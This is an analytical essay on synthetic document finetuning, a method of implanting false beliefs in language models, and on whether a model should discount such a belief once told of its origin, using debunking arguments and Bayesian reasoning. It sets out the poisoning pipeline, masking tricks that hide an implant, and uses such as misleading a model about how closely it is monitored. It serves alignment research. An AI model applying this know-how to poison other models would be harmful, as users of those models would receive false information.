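# Whether language models discount a belief once told it was implanted by fabricated training data

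## How a false fact is implanted in a language model

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model (LLM), a version of Anthropic's Claude, on tens of thousands of invented documents in which the correct temperature is 450°F. The model then gave the false figure as its own advice. If someone told the model that researchers had written false documents about baking and trained it on them, it might repeat 450°F, go back to 350°F, or answer that it no longer has good grounds for either figure. How it should respond depends on how strong this information about its training is as evidence, and researchers have begun to test how models actually respond.

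A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. This reduces the loss, which measures the size of the model's error. The model picks up facts from the text rather than having them entered one at a time. For example, a pretrained model connects cakes with 350°F because many recipes do. It has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which the collected text ends.

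Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and researchers can use it to change almost anything else about the model. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of a conversation, and it leaves the weights unchanged. An operator could write "cakes bake at 450°F" in a system prompt and get much the same advice from the model as fine-tuning would produce, but the sentence would be visible to the model, which could compare it with everything else it has learned. A claim trained into the weights has no visible text that identifies it as an addition. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, which gives it a chance to detect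 an error.

Wang and colleagues list four reasons to implant a false belief in a language model. A model with a chosen false belief about its own situation can serve as a test subject in research on how models go wrong. False knowledge of how to make a poison, for example, could overwrite accurate, dangerous knowledge. A false belief might also bait a badly behaved model into an action that gives it away, or mislead it about how closely its developers are watching. All four uses depend on the model keeping the belief. Yet Wang and colleagues also recommend that anyone who applies the method to a widely deployed model tell the model so, even without naming the false claims, partly because models that come to expect such treatment may stop trusting what people tell them. A developer who follows that advice needs to know how the disclosure affects the belief.

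### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a false fact by further training a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adapted the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, and its version has become a common starting point. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes by a later team, mostly follows that version, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the documents.

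Implanting a false fact begins with writing a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices set by the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context includes an invented discoverer (a Dr Elena Marconi, in 2018), a name for the effect, and equally fictional accounts of an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study and a Swiss hedge fund that profited from the discovery. Such detail makes a claim easier to believe. It also answers questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year would have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Without those answers, two documents based on the description may give different ones.

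The researchers draw a short list of key facts from this description. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and expands each type into ideas for particular documents. It writes several drafts for each idea. Finally, it criticises and rewrites every draft, removing leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any passage that reveals the truth.

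Wang and colleagues at first reported that rewriting the drafts greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction saying that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts therefore sometimes contradicted it, and the rewriting had been fixing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting produced a more modest gain. This is consistent with experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who found that documents were much more effective when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly, while realism mattered far less.

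To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts were used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the universe context. Models trained on varied documents differed little from the others when asked about the claim directly, though they used it much more in tasks where it was relevant but unmentioned. A claim that appears in a textbook, a news report and a safety manual seems to become connected to more of what the model already knows.

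For the training itself, Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, already tuned as an assistant. They implanted one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (about 20 million tokens in total) mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents for one claim with a small Claude model cost about $80. Agreement with the false claim typically appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though less plausible claims continued to benefit from more.

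The researchers trained the model with a pretraining-style loss, so it learned to predict the text of the documents just as it had earlier learned to predict web text. In the standard version of the method, the training data includes no conversations in which an assistant recommends 450°F. The model is trained on documents about hot ovens and, when a user later asks, gives the figure as its own view. Because the model has to generalise from documents to answers, SDF is closer to how models ordinarily acquire beliefs than training on the desired answers would be.

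A model trained on thousands of documents about a single subject starts to bring up that subject in unrelated conversations. After training on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention Relyvrio to someone who had asked about careers in healthcare policy. To guard against this, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and masked it in the loss, so that the model read the tag but was not trained to produce it. The model learns that text after the tag dwells on Relyvrio, while the untagged web pages in the training mixture do not. Users' questions have no tag either, so the model mostly avoids bringing up Relyvrio where it is irrelevant but keeps the false belief.

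The tag matters for any experiment that tells a model about its training, because a model that constantly brings up one subject could name the belief the experimenter means without having assessed any belief. Slocum and colleagues saw signs of this. Models trained without the tag sometimes named the implanted subject when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. Models trained with the tag and the web pages could almost never name it.

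### Four classes of claim

How well SDF works depends heavily on the claim. Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into three classes by plausibility, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth, subtle falsehoods.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What earlier training holds against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing, and the claim often looks plausible from the start |
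| Before the knowledge cutoff | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour | Text about the real event, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on a closer look |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The classes are rules of thumb, and the last one covers a wide range of claims. Wang and colleagues use it for both the cake claim, with its companion advice to use frozen butter, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location. Slocum and colleagues used a finer measure, the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before any SDF. This predicted the success of the implant fairly well (an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests). The same model's ratings of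 the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted it less well.

High scores in the first class can overstate the effect of the fabricated documents. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event never happened. A model already leans towards that version before it is trained on the documents.

The class also determines what a model can fall back on if it sets the implanted belief aside. For an event after the training cutoff, it has no earlier knowledge. For the cake claim, it has what it learned from all the recipes it read, which SDF does not erase. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In one chain of thought, the model mentioned both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still settled on 450°F.

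### What "belief" means here

Whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do is an open question, and the experiments are not designed to settle it. Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact loosely, as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". An implanted belief is therefore a claim that the model treats as true in its answers and actions because of SDF. Under this definition, a model can believe a claim and still behave inconsistently with it in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post that replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that could simply be checked.

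Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but when they gave it descriptions of both the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. On the behavioural definition, the model is best described as believing the false claim in some settings and not in others, so any single score depends on which settings the researcher samples.

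Studies usually report the belief rate, the share of scored answers that agree with the implanted claim, but each computes it differently. Slocum and colleagues mostly had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judge whether an answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and they excluded answers that fitted neither clearly. For events after the cutoff they also excluded refusals, which made up about a fifth of the trained models' answers to open questions and half of the untrained model's. This scoring would exclude nearly all the answers of a model that always declined to take a side, which is a problem because suspending judgement is one of the responses of interest.

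There is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to recite a claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, then gave the models tasks that didn't ask about the claims directly. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, build a web page with a sample recipe, and answer questions about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from a chain of guesses. A bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, for example, depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Outside the egregious class, the models used the false claims consistently in the practical tasks, and the claims also shaped their estimates and their reasoning about indirect consequences. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the Fibonacci model built the invented theory into its code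 and cited Dr Marconi. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Implanted claims affect related beliefs less reliably in small models. *What happens when you train models on false facts* measured this effect with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a statement as true. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs shifted less, but the implanted claim did not always spread far.

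A model that uses a false claim is not necessarily committed to it. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models trained on a false claim used it in their code and estimates, but so did models that had only been given the claim in a persuasive system prompt. The two groups behaved differently only when the researchers challenged the claim, for example by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false.

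## When learning the cause of a belief is a reason to give it up

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he won. Someone who has always been sure that Napoleon lost then discovers that somebody once slipped her the first pill. Joyce concludes that the discovery should shake her confidence. It puts her belief "on the dubious list", though it gives her no reason to think that Napoleon won.

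The argument needs three premises:

1. The belief came from a particular process, in this case a pill.
2. The process is truth-insensitive: it is as likely to produce the belief when the belief is false as when it is true. The pill would have worked just as well if Napoleon had won.
3. The believer has no independent evidence, which is whatever bears on the claim apart from the process in doubt.

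If all three hold, she should lower her confidence until she neither asserts nor denies that Napoleon lost. This is suspension of judgement.

The premise about independent evidence matters because most people could check an encyclopedia, or recall a history lesson from before they took the pill, and would then have little reason to change their minds. Showing that a belief has a cause is also not enough to discredit it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), White gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief, but it is also a good reason for it, since parents usually give that name to boys. "You only believe that because of X" is therefore a criticism only if someone explains how X relates to the truth of the belief.

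Joyce argues that evolution gave people their moral beliefs by a process that had nothing to do with whether those beliefs were true. *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology* (Sinclair, 2018) examines the gap between the pill and this conclusion. Joyce tries to close the gap by claiming that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could explain the forces behind moral judgement. Sinclair replies that whether such an account exists depends on what one may assume about moral truth. With SDF the gap is much smaller, because the researchers can describe the whole process. They chose 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, and the real temperature affected that choice only as the figure to avoid.

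Causal-validity reasoning means asking whether the process that caused a belief would have produced it even if the belief were false, and adjusting confidence accordingly. The phrase is not an established term in philosophy. Philosophers call Joyce's argument a debunking argument, and Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, writes about factors that influence a belief but do not bear on its truth. Her definition leaves open whether such an influence is harmful, because every belief reflects some.

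### Rebutting, undercutting and higher-order evidence

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. If a baker believes her cakes should bake at 450°F, and they burn at that temperature, the burnt cakes are a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false, as when the baker learns that the author of her cookbook made up the temperatures. In the usual example, an object looks red, but the observer learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Its appearance is then no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

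A rebutting defeater gives someone reason to deny what she believed, while an undercutting defeater returns her to whatever her other evidence supports. For a claim about an event after a model's knowledge cutoff, an undercutting defeater could mean suspending judgement, whereas for the cake claim it means going back to 350°F.

A notice of origin (what a model is told about where a belief came from) can contain both kinds of defeater. "We wrote the documents about baking ourselves" is an undercutting defeater, while "The temperature in them is wrong" is a rebutting one. A model that returns to 350°F after hearing the second may be taking the researcher's word for it without reasoning about what caused its belief. The wording and detail of a notice therefore matter a great deal.

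The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In a standard example, a pilot in a small unpressurised aircraft works out whether she has enough fuel, then learns that thin air may have impaired her reasoning. This warning has no direct bearing on the fuel. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) contrasts such warnings with ordinary news. An updated weather forecast may require him to lower his confidence in sunshine tomorrow, but unlike learning that he is exhausted or drugged, it does not suggest that he reasoned badly before.

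*Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2013) describes the difference in terms of how the earlier belief looks in hindsight. Someone who learns about the red lamp can still say her earlier belief was reasonable given what she knew, but someone who learns that thin air had impaired her reasoning has evidence that her conclusion was never justified.

A notice of origin could work in either way, depending on how one thinks of SDF. If the model is like a reader in a library of forged books, nothing went wrong with its reasoning, and the notice works like the news about the lamp. If SDF is more like hypnosis, the model never weighed any evidence, and researchers adjusted its weights until it gave the answer they wanted. The notice would then show that the belief was never justified.

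The training method is the same as in pretraining, which supports comparing the model to a reader of forged books. But a careful reader who found thousands of books asserting an inverse cube law of gravity would notice the conflict with the rest of physics, and the model often fails to, which supports the comparison to hypnosis. On either comparison, learning that the belief was implanted removes the support for it. The comparisons differ in what else the model should doubt. A reader of forged books should distrust what they contained, while a victim of hypnosis should also distrust her sense of what is plausible on the subject, since the hypnotist may have altered that too.

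### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after learning the cause = odds on independent evidence × P(belief | true, process) / P(belief | false, process)

The fraction is the probability that the process would produce the belief if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would produce the belief if the claim were false. It measures how strongly having the belief counts as evidence for the claim.

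Suppose the independent evidence gives a claim a probability of 2%, or odds of 2 to 98, and the process produces the belief 90% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. The ratio of those two rates is 0.9/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 36 to 98, a probability of about 27%. If the process produces the belief equally often whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%.

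| Probability on independent evidence | Ratio of 18 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 33% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 96% |

The formula leaves out the model's confidence before the notice. A model may be 95% sure of the implanted claim, but the training produced that confidence along with the belief, so it is not further evidence. A rise from 2% to 95% would be justified only if the process were about 930 times as likely to produce the belief when the claim is true as when it is false. If the process is equally likely to produce the belief either way, the ratio is 1 and the model should return to 2%. Discounting, or lowering confidence because of what one has learned about a belief's cause, can therefore be almost total, or very slight when other evidence strongly supports the claim.

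How well the training works does not matter either. A method that implants a belief equally often for true and false claims has a likelihood ratio of 1, whether it succeeds 99% of the time or 30%.

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF works better on claims that the model already considered likely. Those claims are more often true, so SDF's success is not completely independent of the truth. But treating a successful implant as even weak additional evidence for the claim would count the same evidence twice, because the model's earlier knowledge made the claim easier to implant, and that knowledge is already included in the independent evidence.

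The ratio can also fall below 1. Researchers who study false beliefs choose false claims on purpose, so a model that knows this should treat the fact that a belief was implanted as evidence that it is false. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly notes that evidence of a flawed process may also be weak evidence against the belief itself. Such evidence is partly a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one.

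Often the believer is not sure that the process affected her. In an example from Vavova, participants in an experiment watch a video, then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and leave convinced that it works. An email then tells them that for half of them the video contained subliminal cues that made them read the data in a particular way, but not which half. A participant cannot reasonably argue that, since pet therapy works, she must have missed the cues. The experimenter, however, can reasonably assume that she herself was not primed. She might have been, just as she might be a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence that makes it probable.

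Under the odds rule, an even chance of interference can remove most of a belief's value as evidence. Suppose researchers toss a coin. If it lands heads, they implant the claim, and the training always succeeds. If it lands tails, they leave the model to the ordinary process, with its ratio of 18. The model then has a 95% chance of holding the belief if the claim is true and a 52.5% chance if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1.8, so a claim that is 2% likely on independent evidence becomes only about 3.6% likely. The ordinary process rarely produces belief in a false claim, so when a model believes an unlikely claim, the coin probably landed heads.

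### Implants that work and implants that happen to be right

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, who has a tiny device in his head that a surgeon implanted without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature around him and causes him to have accurate beliefs about it. Lehrer used the case to argue against the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Truetemp is right every time, but he has no idea why he has these thoughts or whether to trust them.

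The case also shows that implantation itself does not discredit a belief. If Truetemp learns only that a surgeon put something in his head that gives him thoughts about temperature, he should become much less sure of them. If he then learns that it is an excellent thermometer, he should trust them again, perhaps more than before. The beliefs came from an implant throughout, and only his estimate of how closely they follow the facts changed.

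A developer could likewise use SDF to teach a model real news from after its knowledge cutoff. If the developer told the model that a machine had written the documents and that people had checked every claim against good sources, the model would have no reason to give up what it had learned. A model that dropped every belief described to it as "synthetic" would be reacting to that word without considering whether the claims had been checked.

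Truetemp's position before he hears about the thermometer is harder to judge. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* raises the general question with a detective whose belief comes from a reliable process but who has evidence to the contrary. If rationality depends only on the reliability of the process, he may keep the belief. The odds rule gives a different answer if he applies it to what he has reason to think about the process, because the ratio then has to reflect only the information he has.

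The same applies to an implanted belief that happens to be true, as in Joyce's example, since Napoleon did lose at Waterloo. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can consider it lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error if it concerned how they formed the belief. If a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, learning about the hypnosis should make her doubt it, just as reading in an old atlas that the capital is Augusta should.

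She adds that people should revise even when they happen to be right. A layperson who thinks the dinosaur *Barosaurus* was small should change her mind on learning that the world's experts disagree, even if the experts are wrong. Anyone who answers "but Napoleon *did* lose, so I took the right pill" is using the pill's effect as evidence that it was the right pill. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes a closely related pattern that philosophers call bootstrapping, in which a reasoner dismisses a warning about her reliability by relying on the conclusions that the warning puts in doubt.

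### The parity problem

A language model told where a belief came from might point out that *all* its beliefs came from training on text. It learned both 350°F and 450°F that way. If this is a reason to doubt one figure, it seems to be a reason to doubt the other, and everything else the model knows.

Recipes give 350°F because people bake cakes, and readers would complain to a recipe writer if their cakes came out burnt or raw. If cakes needed 450°F, most recipes would give that temperature instead. The synthetic documents would give 450°F whatever temperature cakes needed. The network learns from both kinds of text in the same way, but they differ before training in whether their content depends on the facts. A description of the process that omits this difference is too broad.

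Ordinary and fabricated training data differ in degree. The web also contains myths, advertising and errors that one site has copied from another, and a thousand pages that repeat a single source may be little better evidence than the source itself. A model with good causal-validity reasoning would have some doubts about ordinary training data too, but it would have no reason to doubt recipes as much as fabricated documents.

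People face a version of the parity problem. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that depend on how the world is. He later realised that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction and Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups had heard the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, but if such a discovery always required people to give up a belief, they would have to give up most of their beliefs.

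White doubts that learning the cause of a belief has any special force. On Vavova's account of his argument, Cohen's worry is really about disagreement, since intelligent people with the same evidence think otherwise. She replies that the worry remains even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed the entire population, the fact that everyone agrees is not reassuring. Her reply also applies to language models. The original version of a model disagrees with the version that researchers trained to believe the 450°F claim, but telling the trained version that its belief was implanted would give it just as much reason for doubt if the researchers had altered every copy in existence.

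White also sees a danger of general scepticism. If people may keep a belief only when they have independent reason to think that they got it right, they must give up almost all their beliefs, because no one can check all her beliefs without relying on some of them. White concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to rely on their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova agrees that the demand is too strong but proposes a weaker one. People need to revise to the extent that they have good independent reason to think that they are *mistaken*, not merely because they lack independent reason to think that they are right.

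The choice between these principles determines which beliefs a language model can keep. In a conversation without outside tools, a model has little to go on except its training and what the user writes. If it needed independent reassurance about each belief, it would have to give up nearly all of them. Under Vavova's principle, it can keep 350°F because nobody has given it a reason to think that recipes are wrong, but it should discount 450°F once it learns where that figure came from. It can assess the notice using everything else it knows, including what it knows about recipes and researchers. If someone told it that *all* its training data were fabricated, it would have no basis for judging the claim, and the principle would not determine what it should believe.

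Vavova's principle still requires judgement. She thinks Cohen probably should revise his belief, because he considered the two universities equally good, yet they led students to opposite conclusions. He could keep it if he had independent reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that the cause of a belief can matter even in less clear "gray cases", where it is a worry but not a reason to give the belief up.

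It can also be difficult to tell which evidence is independent. Suppose someone tells the Fibonacci model that its belief about financial traders came from fabricated documents. The model might cite an analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-imaging study in support of the belief, but it learned of both from the same documents, so it has to set them aside too. Vavova acknowledges that philosophers have more work to do on what counts as independent. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* discusses a person who draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that he is bad at statistics. He cannot resolve the doubt by going over the same statistics again. A model would make the corresponding error if it checked an implanted belief against other claims from the same universe context.

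### Whether such evidence can defeat a belief at all

Lasonen-Aarnio questions whether evidence that a belief came from a flawed process always counts against that belief. Suppose a belief is justified when it results from correct rules of reasoning. Someone can follow those rules perfectly and then receive misleading evidence that she did not, such as a false report that she has taken a mind-altering drug. If the report makes her belief unjustified, then following the rules was not enough, and she also needed to have no evidence that she had broken them. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this a two-tiered theory of justification.

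Such a theory can lead to conflicting instructions. Under the rules for weighing evidence, the person should keep her belief, but under the rule about defeaters, she should suspend judgement. Lasonen-Aarnio considers three responses: adopting a single master rule that covers every case, accepting that some dilemmas have no solution, and ranking the rules. She finds problems with each, and concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is not.

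One of her examples applies directly to the odds rule. A person learns that a drug has left him prone to mistakes whenever he updates his probabilities, though everything will seem normal to him. If he updates on this news, he has reason to distrust the result, and he can't remove that doubt by calculating, because the doubt is about his calculations.

Defenders of defeat have replied. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, disputes her argument, dividing it into the case for a two-tiered theory and the claim that such a theory cannot avoid dilemmas. Conee (2021) restates the problem that a master rule would be too complex to guide people, which is the purpose of such rules. He considers this reasoning forceful against theories that make justification depend on following rules. A view that ties justification to the total evidence instead can avoid the objection.

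Agolli sorts the views in the wider debate by how they treat a misleading warning. On defeat views, the warning removes the person's justification, so she should give up the belief. On the right-reason view, which the philosopher Michael Titelbaum defends, she should reject the warning because her original reasoning was sound. On level-splitting views, she may be justified both in keeping the belief and in thinking that it is unjustified.

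The disagreement matters less when the notice is true. If SDF resembles hypnosis, a model that believes the 450°F claim because of SDF has no sound reasoning about ovens, so the right-reason view does not protect its belief. If SDF is more like a library of forgeries, the notice is an ordinary undercutting defeater, like the red lamp. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks her argument casts doubt on ordinary defeat too, but it is hard to accept that people who know about the lamp can keep trusting the colour they see.

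False notices are more contentious. If a researcher tells an unaltered model that its belief in 350°F came from fabricated documents, a defeat theorist would say the model should become less confident, at least if it has reason to trust the researcher, while a right-reason theorist would say it should hold firm. An experimenter who scores the model's answer has to choose between these views.

In later work that Agolli discusses, Lasonen-Aarnio focuses on dispositions, or general tendencies to respond in a certain way, rather than single beliefs. Someone who ignores a credible warning may still have a justified belief, but her tendency to ignore such warnings will usually lead her into error, because most of them are correct. It would be better to heed only the accurate warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people normally cannot do this, since they would have to be sensitive to errors they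 had failed to notice. Agolli argues that some AI agents might be able to, in which case an agent that accepts a warning but keeps its belief is not always malfunctioning.

For a model without that ability, the best policy depends on how often the notices it receives are true. A researcher who has just carried out SDF is a good source on whether a belief was implanted, but an anonymous user who makes the same claim may not know how the model was trained. A model that always accepted such claims could be persuaded to give up anything it knows.

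## What a model can be told, and how far each notice should move it

When a false claim reaches a model through its prompt, the model can see where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked field of the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Whenever the unmodified model went along with one of these facts, it almost always named the prompt as the source. After SDF the model has no visible source to name, so someone has to tell it, and that person can be more or less exact. Notices about the cake claim could run from vague to specific:

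1. "We implanted one of your beliefs."
2. "We implanted one of your beliefs about baking."
3. "We implanted your belief that cakes bake at 450°F."
4. "To implant it, we had another model write 40,000 documents that give 450°F, and nobody cared whether the figure was right."
5. The same statement, with some of the documents attached.

A particular belief is more likely to be the implanted one if the notice names its subject, and more likely still if the notice names the claim itself. Vavova's example of discovering that a favourite biology textbook is badly out of date works like a notice that names the subject. The reader doesn't know which sentences are wrong, so she should be a little less sure of everything she learned from the book, but no less sure of what she knows about French history.

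A model might resist such a notice by reasoning that nearly all its beliefs came from ordinary training, so this one probably did too. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, requires such an inference to use the most specific facts for which the reasoner knows the odds. If the model knows that a tenth of its beliefs about baking are implants, the low rate across all its beliefs is no longer a reason to trust a belief about baking.

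A description of how the researchers made the documents lets the model work out whether the process had any connection with the truth. The documents also show which other claims arrived with the implanted one, so the model can set those aside too. But a corpus of 20 million tokens is too long for most conversations, so a researcher would have to pick a sample. Sutradhar and Roger note that models make up further details about an implanted belief after SDF, so some of the false support may not be in the corpus at all. One of their models invented authorities for a false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated.

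### Machine-written, indifferent to truth, and false

A researcher might tell the model that a machine wrote the documents, that nobody who produced them cared whether the claim was true, or that the claim is false. These are different notices, though any one of them can easily seem to imply the others.

A model can conclude very little about whether a document is true just from the fact that a machine wrote it. Sutradhar and Roger trained their models on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, but also on documents about true ones, so that the marked field would not become a signal that whatever followed was false. A model told only that a machine wrote its sources has to estimate how likely it is that anyone checked them.

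If the documents that implanted a belief were written without regard for the truth, they don't support the belief, but it may still be true. In a post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one set Claude never does this, and in the other it often does. Researchers could train a model on either set regardless of how Claude really behaves, so a belief that came from one of them is not evidence about Claude's behaviour.

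Only the statement that the claim is false counts directly against it. Of the three statements, only the one about indifference is a pure undercutting defeater, and it is hard to make without also hinting that the claim is false, as a researcher does by saying "we study false beliefs." A researcher could avoid this by preparing claims in pairs, as Sutradhar and Roger did when they gave every false fact a true counterpart, and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to implant. If the researcher then told the model about the coin toss, the model would learn how its belief was chosen without learning whether it was the true or the false one.

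### A rule for mixing two possibilities

After a notice, the model has two possibilities to consider. If this belief is the implanted one, and the process was truth-insensitive, only the independent evidence should count (the odds rule with a ratio of 1). If it is some other belief that the researchers implanted, the old confidence can stand. The new confidence is an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

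new confidence = q × confidence on independent evidence + (1 − q) × old confidence

Here q is the probability that this belief is the implanted one. The rule applies the law of total probability, and the numbers that follow are hypothetical examples.

Suppose a model's confidence in an implausible claim is 0.95, but its independent evidence supports a probability of only 0.02. Let q be the probability, after a notice, that the claim was implanted. A vague notice might put q at 0.001, which lowers the model's confidence to 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.95, or 0.949. If a fairly trustworthy person says that this particular claim was implanted, q might be 0.9, and confidence falls to 0.018 + 0.095, or 0.113. If the claim is instead about a plausible recent event, with a probability of 0.6 on independent evidence, the same notice lowers confidence only to 0.54 + 0.095, or 0.635.

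If the researcher adds that the implanted claim is false, the first term becomes zero, so the independent evidence no longer affects the result, which is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 in either case.

| What the notice picks out | q | Implausible claim (0.02) | Plausible event (0.6) | Either one, if the researcher adds that the implanted claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some belief | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
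| A belief on this subject | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.855 |
| This claim, from a fairly trustworthy source | 0.9 | 0.113 | 0.635 | 0.095 |
| This claim, beyond doubt | 1 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0 |

For the implausible claim, telling the model that the writers ignored the truth has almost the same effect as telling it that the claim is false (0.113 against 0.095). For the plausible event, the two results differ by more than half the scale. Claims like the inverse cube law are therefore a poor test of whether a model can tell the two statements apart.

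The top row of the table shows that a vague warning should change little. Pollock discusses a similar case, a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but one will win, so he concludes that nobody should flatly believe that any given ticket will lose. Likewise, when a model is correctly told that researchers implanted one of its beliefs, any given belief is very unlikely to be the implanted one. The model would have no good way to respond if it could only keep or drop beliefs, but with degrees of confidence it can become slightly less confident in all of them. Pollock similarly argues that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion outright may still weaken it.

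In the gray cases that Yarandi describes, a small doubt gives the believer a practical reason to investigate, even though it does not justify giving up the belief. A model with a search tool could look up a doubtful figure before putting it into someone's oven controller.

The first term of the rule also changes when the model does not know how careful the writers were. Suppose it is certain that researchers implanted its belief about the recent event, but all it knows about the documents is that a machine wrote them. If somebody checked the claim properly, a confidence of 0.95 would still be reasonable; if not, it should be 0.6. If the model thinks the two cases are equally likely, its confidence should be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.775.

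### What the rule assumes

The rule treats 0.95 as the confidence the model *should* have if nobody implanted the belief. This is a generous assumption for the implausible claim, because ordinary training would have to supply enough evidence to raise its probability from 2% to 95%. If it did not, the model was overconfident before the notice, and averaging in 0.95 preserves part of the mistake.

q should also be higher than a simple count of beliefs implies, especially when the belief is implausible. Suppose ordinary training leads the model to believe 93% of true claims of a certain kind and 0.1% of false ones, which is about what a justified rise in confidence from 2% to 95% requires. Ordinary training would then lead it to believe a claim this unlikely only about 2% of the time, whereas an implant would produce the belief every time (if SDF always works). Holding the belief therefore raises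 the odds that it was implanted about fiftyfold, and q rises from 0.001 to about 0.05. The vague notice now lowers the model's confidence to about 0.90, which is still a modest fall. For a plausible event, which ordinary training would more often lead the model to believe, the same reasoning raises q only to about 0.002.

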